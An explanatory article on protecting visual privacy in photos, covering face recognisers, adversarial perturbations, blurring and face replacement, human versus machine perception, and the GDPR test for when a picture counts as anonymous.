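# Hiding image content from machines and from people while keeping pictures natural to look at

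## What visual privacy tools must hide, and from whom

Visual privacy protection means changing a photograph or video so that some viewers can no longer learn a particular thing from it, such as a person's name or the characters on a number plate, while others can still use and enjoy the picture. In the most familiar example, Google Street View blurs the faces and plates that its software detects. Other tools make changes too small for most people to notice, or replace a real face with an invented one. Full encryption would hide more than any of these methods, but the resulting image would not be worth posting.

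A woman posts a photo of herself at a street café on a social network. The photo also shows a man she does not know, eating at the next table, and a parked car with a readable number plate. She wants her friends to recognise her, but she does not want a face search engine to connect the photo with her name and with every other photo of her on the web. The man never agreed to be in the picture, so neither her friends nor any software should learn who he is, though the picture can still show that somebody was sitting there. Nobody looking at the photo needs to read the number plate, so neither people nor programs should be able to, but the car itself can stay.

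### Machines, people, or both

In security research, the adversary is the party that a protection has to defeat. *Visual Content Privacy Protection*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), sorts the field by adversary.

A machine adversary is software that extracts the private information from the picture. Face recognisers are the main example. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* is open to everyone, and the company promises results within five seconds of an upload. A neighbour who uploads the café photo there counts as a machine adversary, because the software finds the name for him. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, reported that the face-search company Clearview AI has a prototype that could follow a match with automated research on the person's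 background and associates. Software can also detect things that no onlooker could. Zhao and colleagues give the example of heart rate, which a program can work out from video because the heartbeat slightly changes the gloss of the skin.

A human adversary learns the information by looking at the picture. This takes no equipment, and the information has to be hidden before the wrong person opens the picture. People also have knowledge that software mostly lacks. Someone who knows a person in the picture might recognise them by their clothes or the outline of their body, so hiding the face may not be enough.

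Zhao and colleagues' category for machines and people together covers only pictures that must hide private information from people and most software while staying useful to a chosen program. One example is footage from a home camera that detects falls without recording a recognisable scene. The café photo is not in this category because no chosen program needs to use it. They place the number plate under the human adversary, reasoning that a change strong enough to stop people tends to stop software as well, while the reverse does not hold.

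That reasoning is safe enough for a plate under solid paint, but less safe for facts that a picture gives away in several places. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a street photo that a multimodal model (one that handles both pictures and text) had placed in Columbus, Ohio. The model used other details of the scene and answered Columbus again. The café photo has the same weakness, since the style of the plate, the shop signs and the buildings can all indicate where it was taken.

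*Image Privacy Protection* (Wen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) categorizes privacy by what a picture exposes rather than by who is looking. Its observable privacy and machine privacy roughly match the human and machine adversaries, but it adds contextual privacy, which is weakened when someone combines the picture with other data. For example, editing the café photo cannot prevent a friend from naming the café in a comment below it.

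### How a face recogniser matches pictures

According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a face recogniser has three parts. A detector finds the face, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 or 256 by 256 pixels (a phone photo may be 3,000 by 4,000). Hairs and skin pores disappear at that size. A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers called an embedding (the National Academies prefer "template"). Finally, a comparator uses two embeddings to compute a single number for how alike the faces are.

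The trick is to train the network so that distance between embeddings means difference between people. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this with 128 numbers per face. They trained on photos in groups of three: an anchor *a*, another photo *p* of the same person, and a photo *n* of somebody else. The aim was that, for every such group,

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

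Here f(a) is the embedding of photo *a*, each side contains a squared distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Two photos of one person should lie closer together than photos of two different people. They scaled all embeddings to length one, so the squared distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. In their illustration, which shows the same faces under different lighting and from different angles, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly separated every same-person pair from every different-person pair.

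*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress, distinguishes two ways a recogniser can use such a distance. Verification compares a new face with one known face, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a whole database for anyone who matches, which is the threat to the people in the café photo. An October 2025 report by NPL, Britain's National Physical Laboratory, explains that an identification search generally has two settings: how many top matches to return, and how similar a stored face must be to make the list. To protect the woman, her stored photos have to fall below the similarity threshold or off the end of the list, so it does not help her much if her name only drops from first place to third.

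Without protection, the woman will probably be identified if the database holds a good picture of her. The National Academies reported that the leading algorithms of 2023 were 99.9 percent accurate in searches of 12 million mugshots. The Japanese company NEC has since reached an error rate of 0.07 percent on a mugshot test of that size, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (2025). Mugshots are posed and evenly lit, and accuracy drops sharply when the subject does not cooperate. But the woman is looking straight at the camera, so her picture is probably close to a mugshot in this respect. The man is harder to match, but he can't count on going unidentified.

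### Perturbing, obscuring and replacing

One of the three main ways tools alter pictures is *perturbing* them, which means making small pixel changes computed to alter a model's output. A good perturbation moves the embedding of a woman's face away from those of her other photos, while the picture looks the same to her friends. This works because recognisers rely on faint pixel patterns that people ignore.

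*Obscuring* means visibly removing detail. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Pixelation divides an area into squares and fills each with its average colour. A solid mask covers the area.

*Replacement* swaps private content for invented content that looks real. The man could get a made-up face and the plate a made-up number, or the car could vanish and leave a stretch of plausible street. Zhao and colleagues call this synthesis, and they found researchers using it against machines as well as against people, so the choice of method does not by itself reveal the adversary. (Some tools also encrypt part of a picture, so that a viewer with a key can restore it.)

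For perturbations and related methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, write the aim as two conditions. The owner turns the original picture x into a protected one, x̃, such that

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

The first condition keeps the difference *d* between the two pictures within a small limit ε, so that the picture keeps its value for people. The second requires the unwanted system *F* to miss the answer *y*, such as the woman's name, even after some further processing *g*. That processing may be ordinary compression or a deliberate attempt to undo the protection. If *d* measures only how far the pixels have changed, an invented face fails the first condition badly, even though it may still look fine.

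### Invisible and natural

The field needs separate words for perceptibility, which is how readily a person notices that someone has altered a picture, and naturalness, which is how much the picture looks like an ordinary photograph, whether or not anyone has altered it. A faint perturbation is meant to be imperceptible even to a viewer who has the original alongside. Suppose instead that a woman posts a photo in which the face of a man at the next table has been replaced with an invented one. Most of his face has changed, and anyone with both versions would see it at once. But her friends have only the version she posted, and if the fake face is believable, the picture looks natural and they have no particular reason to suspect it.

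People seem to have trouble spotting good face replacements. In the user study for *FLUID* (2025), a face replacement method, 25 graduate students looked at one face at a time and guessed whether a generative model had altered it. They flagged the results of *FLUID* and of an older tool, DeepPrivacy2, about as rarely as real photographs. They spotted the results of other methods by tiny flaws, sometimes outside the face. The students were looking for fakes, so the test was, if anything, stricter than scrolling through a friend's photos. *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021) tested more crowded pictures, with four to ten people in the foreground and background, and its participants also found replaced faces very hard to tell from untouched ones.

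Researchers also measure the two properties separately. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) score image quality in two halves, one comparing the protected face with the original and the other rating the protected face on its own. Zhao and colleagues ask whether a picture contains anything obviously false, and separately whether people get the same information from it as before. The man's new face would do well on the first question and fail the second, which is what he needs.

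Usability is how well the protected picture still serves its purpose and how easily a person can apply the protection. A natural-looking face that is not the woman's own would spoil the photo for her friends. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested a method meant for her situation, which hides identity from machines but lets acquaintances recognise the person. Participants judged protected photos of celebrities, who stood in for friends, and identified the right person in 513 of 564 valid answers (90.96 percent). When they chose between methods, nobody picked the ones that synthesised a different-looking face. Celebrities are an imperfect stand-in because people have seen so many pictures of them, but the preference is easy to believe. Participants who tried the privacy assistant in *Imago Obscura* (2025) felt similarly about whole pictures. Some accepted small edits but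 refused any that changed the moment the picture captured, and they accepted replaced content only as far as it looked realistic.

A protection is precise to the extent that it removes only the private information. A change can be invisible and still be imprecise. Wei and colleagues compared the pulse signal that software recovers from a face before and after protection, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.57 for an invisible perturbation and 0.80 for a method that left visible noise, so the noisy face would be more useful to a doctor checking a patient's pulse on a video call.

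### Two kinds of protection

Zhao and colleagues distinguish protection against machines from protection against people. Their own labels are in brackets.

| | Against machines | Against people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the change targets | Only the features that the software uses (high precision) | A whole area, with all the detail in it (generalization) |
| How strong it is | Slight, and hard for people to see (transparent level) | Enough to remove the private detail from view (sufficient level) |
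| What stays usable | Nearly everything, for people and for other software (high usability) | The rest of the picture, or a rough version of the hidden part (visual usability) |

For example, adding a little noise to a photo of a number plate can stop a program from reading it while any person still can, but erasing the characters prevents both from reading it.

Hiding content from people does not have to spoil a picture as much as the column on people suggests. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tool can remove enough detail in two very different ways, with a conspicuous filter or with realistic fake content. Fake content avoids an ugly patch, but welcome viewers cannot tell what is real either. A friend who sees the café photo may believe she has seen the real face of the man at the next table.

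The column on machines now looks too optimistic. It assumed high precision was possible because recognition software usually does one task with a fixed set of features, so the protector need disturb only those. That is still true of a face search engine, but a multimodal model will answer almost any question about a picture. In tests by Xu and colleagues on unprotected street photos, GPT-5, by now an old model, named the right country for about 99 percent of them and the right city for 32 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that such models can infer places, activities and social context even where face recognition fails. A perturbation that keeps the woman's name out of a face search could therefore leave software able to learn much else from the picture.

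"High usability" also refers only to the finished picture. The ranking reverses for ease of use. Zhao and colleagues themselves observe that many perturbation methods need heavy computing and expert knowledge, while anyone can blur or pixelate a face on an ordinary device, and that most people outside research still do so.

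## Why a change too small to see can mislead a machine but not a person

A perturbation can keep the woman in the café photo out of a face search only if the search software and her friends respond differently to the same pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how differently the two can respond. They took photos that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it answer "ostrich". For a picture x and a wrong answer l, they wanted the change r that solves this problem:

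minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change, f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps each of the m pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every picture they tried. The average change over 64 photos was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

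Whether a change misleads a classifier depends much more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51 percent right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same changes also worked on networks that had played no part in computing them, though less often. Examples made for one small network fooled a smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it. The woman depends on this tendency, called transfer, because she cannot run a face search company's model. She has to compute her perturbation on a surrogate, a model she can run herself, and hope that it also works on the company's.

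### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If someone adds a change η to the picture, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no input value may change by more than ε, the score rises most from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of input values, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

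A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has the same size m, and every value changes by one brightness step. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 150,528m. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement (the standard deviation) is m times the square root of 150,528, or about 388m. Choosing the signs so that the changes add up therefore moves the score about 388 times as far. Random signs would need changes of about 388 steps per value to match this, but a value can change by at most 255 steps.

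Real weights differ in size, which makes the ratio smaller, so by this argument 388 is the maximum for a picture of that size. For the 112 by 112 crops that some face recognisers use, the maximum is about 194. A person looking at the picture is not affected this way, because nothing in human vision adds up the pixels with that pattern of signs.

Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes how the model's error J would change with each input value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error:

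η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the right answer. On handwritten digits, with changes of a quarter of the brightness range, one network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People could still read them easily. Training the network on such examples cut its error rate on them to 17.9 percent, while training it on random changes of the same size left the rate at 86.2 percent. That is what one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

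The linear account can't by itself explain why a faint change outweighs the real differences between a cat and a dog, since those differences also add up over all the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also tested the assumption that a network is close to linear around a given picture. It found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, and more of them than a path in a random direction. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already looked for the cause in where the network puts the boundary between two classes. The fast method works well in practice, but its success does not show that the theory behind it is right.

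### Patterns that models use and people miss

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues asked what the faint changes contain. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

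In their main experiment, they took a training photo of, say, a dog, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and changed the label to "cat". They did this to every photo, choosing the new class at random each time, so to a person the training set looked full of wrong labels. Then they trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photos with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training.

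In a harder version, all dogs got the same wrong label, all cats another, and so on. Everything a person could see now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7 percent. It could hardly have learned to recognise real cats unless the perturbations contained patterns that real cat photos also have. (A little of the score in the random version may come from visible features that leaked in with the perturbation, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.)

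This also gives a reason for transfer, because separately trained networks will tend to find the same patterns if those patterns are in the photos. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled photos, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from those photos. If faces work the same way, a recogniser that the woman has never seen will probably rely on some of the same patterns as her surrogate.

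Not every adversarial example works like this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation computed on the original also changed the copies' answers. If so, it had probably altered patterns in the data. Otherwise they called it an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to the original network's weights. Many of the weakest perturbations were bugs, while stronger ones mostly used real patterns.

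Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to transfer, then applied the same small flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. About 86 percent of these examples went back to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95 percent of the time. This makes the faintest protection less dependable for the woman, because the less a perturbation changes her photo, the more likely it is to exploit a quirk of her surrogate that another company's recogniser does not share.

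Crawford and colleagues also weakened one of the original arguments. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network withstood attacks of up to 8 brightness steps on only 2.0 percent of pictures, against 61.6 percent for one trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the supposedly robust photos still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

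Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and activating one also activates others slightly. These overlaps are normally harmless, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features that all overlap with the same target feature. The small effects then add up, much as they do in the linear argument.

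In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. They say there is still no consensus on the mechanism, which seems fair. More than one explanation could be true, though, since a network could store patterns from the data in overlapping form and also have some bugs.

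### What people need to recognise someone

People can recognise faces well without fine patterns. *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) collects 19 findings for computer vision researchers. The first is that people can recognise faces at low resolution, and the second is that they tolerate more degradation the better they know the face. Another is that fine detail alone, without the coarser light and dark areas, is not enough for good recognition. Faint pixel noise therefore leaves intact most of what a friend uses to recognise the woman.

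Machines sometimes do nearly as well as people on coarse pictures. *Machine Learning Techniques for Simulating Human Psychophysical Testing* (2025) compared people with software on faces made of dots of light, as a visual prosthesis might show them. In one version of the test, people did significantly better than the best model at only one of nine quality levels, which used 16 by 16 dots and two shades of grey. In a version with a different kind of dot, people did better at resolutions up to 32 by 32. So the human advantage is clearest when the picture shows very little detail of the face.

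Familiarity makes a bigger difference than any of this. Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, showed people clips from a real security camera. Viewers who knew the people in the clips identified them very well, while viewers who didn't know them did very poorly. Police officers experienced in forensic identification did no better than other viewers who didn't know the people. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (2001), in *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images*, report that viewers make mistakes with unfamiliar faces even in high-quality images with closely matched pose and expression.

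*Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (2025) describes an older experiment in which people sorted photos of two Dutch celebrities by identity. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, sorted them perfectly into two piles, but British participants, who did not, made several piles for each celebrity, as if the photos showed different people.

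A friend can also recognise someone by their clothes, build and setting. Burton and colleagues tested part of this by editing their clips to hide the head, the body or the way the person walked. Hiding the head reduced recognition far more than hiding the body or gait, so people relied mainly on the face even in bad footage. But the man at the next table may still be recognisable with his face hidden. An acquaintance who recognises his coat and knows that he eats at that café every Tuesday has very few candidates to consider, while participants in an experiment don't have that kind of help.

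### Two people looking at the same picture

What a viewer learns from a picture depends on the picture, the viewer's prior knowledge, the viewing conditions, and the viewer's visual system. Invisible perturbations can mislead a machine adversary without affecting a human friend because their visual systems differ. A human adversary, however, has nearly the same visual system as a human friend. If both have the same knowledge and view the same picture under the same conditions, they will learn nearly the same things from it, so no fixed picture can show a fact to one and hide it from the other.

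A protector who wants to hide content from one person but not another therefore needs some other difference between them, such as what they already know. The man's sister may immediately recognise a blurry face that tells a stranger nothing. This doesn't help him, because the people most likely to care where he had lunch, and with whom, know him. Blurring suits the woman better, since she wants her friends to recognise her. It might keep strangers from matching her face to another photo, but it would also spoil the picture.

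Viewing conditions can differ too. A small thumbnail that somebody scrolls past reveals less than the full photo on a large screen, but the woman loses control of this once somebody saves the file and zooms in. A key that lets chosen viewers restore the original creates a more dependable difference. The two people then see different pictures, so the argument does not apply to them.

Some people are colour-blind and some are unusually good at recognising faces, but it is hard to build a protection on such differences, because the woman would have to know that the unwanted viewer has the weaker eyesight. In the café photo, the man's face and the number plate therefore have to be hidden from everyone, including viewers who would have done no harm with them.

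### Perturbations that influence people

Perturbations designed to fool machines can also affect people somewhat, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations against ten networks at once, hoping that a change that fooled all of them might also fool people. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the picture much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. In the main test they changed input values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice.

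Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Sometimes the perturbation pushed a cat towards dog. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but almost completely removed its effect on machines. In each of three groups of pictures, most participants made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up than upside down (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, for example).

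Another part of the experiment showed that the perturbation did not merely make the pictures harder to see. For example, participants saw an aeroplane with a slightly stronger perturbation (up to 40 steps) towards dog and had to say whether it was a cat or a dog. Both answers were wrong, but participants picked the targeted animal more often than chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the perturbation raised the error rate in the brief-viewing test by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (a 95 percent confidence interval; Cohen's d was 0.66, a medium-sized effect). The number of participants in each group exactly matches that of Elsayed and colleagues, so this is probably the same data and not a second confirmation. In a version with no time limit, 50 other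 people misclassified 13.5 percent of the perturbed cats and dogs and 8.9 percent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbation may have worked partly by covering up useful details.

The new experiments set no limit on viewing time and used much weaker perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main tests. They saw two versions of the same photo side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one test the photo might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards cat and the other towards truck. In all three tests, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the machines would have chosen. The average bias was around 4 percentage points in one test and 6 in the other two.

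Even changes of 2 steps had a very small effect on people, who followed the perturbation in 52 percent of the omelette-type trials, where guessing gives 50 percent. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations followed it in 85.3 percent. In these trials, people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When they had to say what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

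Other researchers have disagreed about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial pictures. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to such a picture, even when it looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. People may have been guessing from superficial features such as colour. Many of the pictures in both studies were plainly strange, so the dispute has little bearing on nearly invisible changes to an ordinary photo.

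Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks respond to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also suggests that some patterns that seem meaningless by themselves are entangled with visible features, so changing them may disturb something people use. In one comparison, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people responded more to perturbations from a network using self-attention, which relates distant parts of a picture directly, than to those from a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow edges in the original photo.

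An effect of a few percentage points in a forced choice does not stop the woman's friends from recognising her, but it does mean that "people can't tell" is too strong a description of a faint perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could make a politician look less trustworthy this way, but neither group tested such impressions or whether people could still recognise a face.

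It is less clear why people resist so well. The brain has many feedback connections that most of the tested networks lack, and 63 milliseconds leaves little time to use them. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people learn from richer experience, use vision for more than naming objects, and see a world of solid things. Elsayed and colleagues also mention that people might have adversarial examples of their own that do not carry over from current networks. Searching for them directly would require computing how a person's answer changes with each pixel, which researchers can do for a network but not for a brain.

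### Whether the gap is closing

If machines came to see as people do, there would be less and less for an invisible perturbation to exploit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far apart the two still are. For each network and each class, such as cat, they considered the set of all pictures that the network labels as a cat with at least 90 percent confidence. They then estimated in how many different directions the pictures in that set vary. One of their measures is the *participation ratio*,

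d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of input values and each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If all the variation is in one direction, d is 1. If it is spread equally over all of them, d is D.

For a standard network with 150,528 input values, as in the worked example above, d was more than 130,000. For natural photos of a single kind of thing, it was about 20. The cat set therefore fills almost the whole space of possible pictures, and most of the pictures in it look like pure noise to people. Any photo of something else will then be very close to a picture the network labels "cat", which is what an attacker needs.

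The two numbers are not perfectly comparable. The figure of 20 comes from natural photos, but a person would also recognize a cat in a drawing or in a photo with faint noise, so the set of pictures that people accept must be larger than the set of photos. Even so, the numbers differ by several thousand times, so the gap would still be large after correcting for this.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks of varying robustness on CIFAR-10 photos, which have 3,072 input values. They measured robustness as the share of pictures on which strong attacks fail when limited to changing each value by at most 8 steps. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network with zero robustness, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural photos. When random noise was altered until a network with 71 percent robustness became confident, the resulting pictures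 sometimes looked like real horses, dogs or deer, but only for the classes with the lowest ratios.

The gap narrows as networks become more robust, at least for objects in tiny photos. More training data alone does not seem to close it. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and its sets were nearly as large as they could be. The set for a string of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". But CLIP is from 2021, so this is weak evidence about the newest multimodal models. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which more training data improved resistance to attack, and they note that machines already handle some kinds of ordinary noise better than people do.

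Zhang and colleagues take a much firmer position in their August 2026 survey. They call the gap between human and machine perception a structural property of AI systems, which neither scale nor a decade of new architectures has removed. They conclude that protective perturbations will keep working on future systems as long as those systems learn by the same general method. The history so far supports this, but a weakness can last over ten years without being permanent, and the more robust networks in the 2026 measurements learned by that same general method.

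The mathematical results reviewed in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also do not settle whether adversarial examples can be avoided. They are unavoidable, even for a perfect classifier, if pictures are spread widely enough over the space of all possible pixel values, but avoidable if the pictures of each class are concentrated in a small enough part of that space. Real photos seem closer to the second case, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the impossibility theorems as a warning, not as proof that robust image models cannot exist. Such a model may well exist but still be very hard to find with practical training methods.

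The gap seems large and hard to close, but it is not guaranteed to last. Most of the evidence is about objects, and none of these studies measured the gap for a commercial face recogniser. The companies that run these recognisers also have a reason not to train them for robustness, since doing so usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. But a recogniser that relied on the same cues as people would be as hard to fool as a human adversary who already knows the woman's face, so no faint perturbation could hide her from it without also hiding her from her friends.

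## Deciding who must not see what, and marking it in the picture

Before choosing a method, the owner of a picture has to decide what to hide, from which viewers, and which parts of the picture would reveal it. Software can mark many of those parts, but only the owner knows who the unwanted viewers are.

### Choosing the adversary

A profile photo meant for friends but not for scrapers (programs that copy pictures from websites in bulk) needs protection only from machines, like the woman's face in the café photo. Zhao and colleagues point out that the owner may instead want software to recognise the people in the same photo, but want to hide them from anyone browsing the files. A cloak, a perturbation added to a face picture before release, would not hide them from people browsing the files, and a blur would spoil the profile photo.

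Bystanders in published footage need to be hidden from human viewers, who might know them. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) is a collection of videos for training robots, filmed with cameras that people wear while they work with their hands. The robots only need to see hands and objects, so blurring faces removes little that they need.

Medical videos are harder, because doctors may need to see the same features that identify the patient. They can study a patient's walk with the face covered, but not a drooping mouth. In that case, the hospital could replace the face with an invented one that moves the same way, or keep the real face and restrict who may watch.

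Number plates in street imagery are the easiest case, since few intended viewers need to read them. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, fill plates with plain white so nobody can recover the characters by combining successive video frames.

### When a picture is legally anonymous

Organisations often want their pictures to count as anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The current official explanation of the test for anonymity is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB adopted this version in July for public consultation, so details may still change.

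Data is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. A picture of somebody relates to them, so it is personal data if they can be identified. The EDPB defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so that description identifies him even if his face is blurred.

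The test for identifiability counts only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use. It excludes methods that are impossible, methods that would take disproportionate time, money or labour, and methods the law forbids, provided that the ban works in practice. The chance of identification has to be insignificant, but it does not have to be zero.

People recognise their friends in photos without effort. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people whose knowledge may matter for identification, and it warns against assuming that somebody has no motive to identify a person. A public picture therefore usually has to hide a person's identity from people who know them as well as from face recognition software.

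There are exceptions, because the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The EDPB describes a research institute that keeps a table of patient data under strong security. The institute concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to see the table, even after a leak, so it leaves those people out of its assessment. A hospital could try the same argument for a closely guarded teaching video, although a face is much easier to recognise than a row in a table, and the argument would fail once the video was public.

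Now suppose that the woman in the café photo adds a cloak that defeats every face search engine. Her friends still recognise her at a glance, so the photo is still personal data for them. A face search company might argue that the photo is anonymous from its own point of view. But the page it copied the photo from may well show her name, and the EDPB also counts indirect identification, which includes passing the data to somebody else who can identify the person. The company's customers might include her neighbours. A cloaked photo that friends recognise therefore almost certainly remains personal data, and a company that publishes one should not describe it as anonymous. (Whether the woman herself has any duties under the GDPR is a separate matter, since the law exempts purely personal and household activities.)

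The GDPR's definition of personal data may survive the current reform of EU digital law. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep it, but negotiations are still to come. In practice the test is likely to become stricter anyway, because the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

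### Marking an area or targeting a task

*Privacy Blur* (2025) describes obscuring as two steps. First, a detector produces a mask M, which is 1 for every pixel in a private area and 0 everywhere else. The tool then alters only the pixels where the mask is 1. If X is the original picture and B(X) is a copy blurred all over, the result is

(1 − M) ⊙ X + M ⊙ B(X)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Everything outside the mask stays exactly as it was. Inside the mask, the blur removes detail whether it was private or not, so a strong blur over a face hides the person's identity but also their smile and where they are looking. Buettner and colleagues checked how well software could still locate body points such as eyes and shoulders after they had blurred the heads in their street recordings. On a scale where identical results before and after would score 100, the software scored 54.1.

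A perturbation can be more precise because it targets a task instead of an area. A cloak may stop a program from matching a woman's face to her other photos but still let it detect the face and estimate her age. This is ideal if she wants to hide only her identity, and only from the program. *InfoScrub* (2020) aimed for similar precision with visible changes by generating a picture that resembled the original but lacked selected private attributes.

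### Faces, bodies and whole pictures

Covering only the face preserves most of the scene. Buettner and colleagues' tool blurs the head from hair to chin but not the neck or shoulders, and it does not blur heads seen only from behind. This is reasonable when the likely viewers are strangers labelling traffic scenes. A friend could still recognise the person by their build or coat, and even a stranger can sometimes identify them from what remains visible. *Imago Obscura*, which describes an image privacy assistant, gives the example of a climbing gym photo in which the climber's face is hidden but a tattoo could still identify them.

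Covering the whole body hides the tattoo, clothes and build, but also the pose and what the person is doing. The surroundings remain visible, so a person sitting outside their own front door is easy to identify even as a solid silhouette, as is someone next to a spouse whose face is visible.

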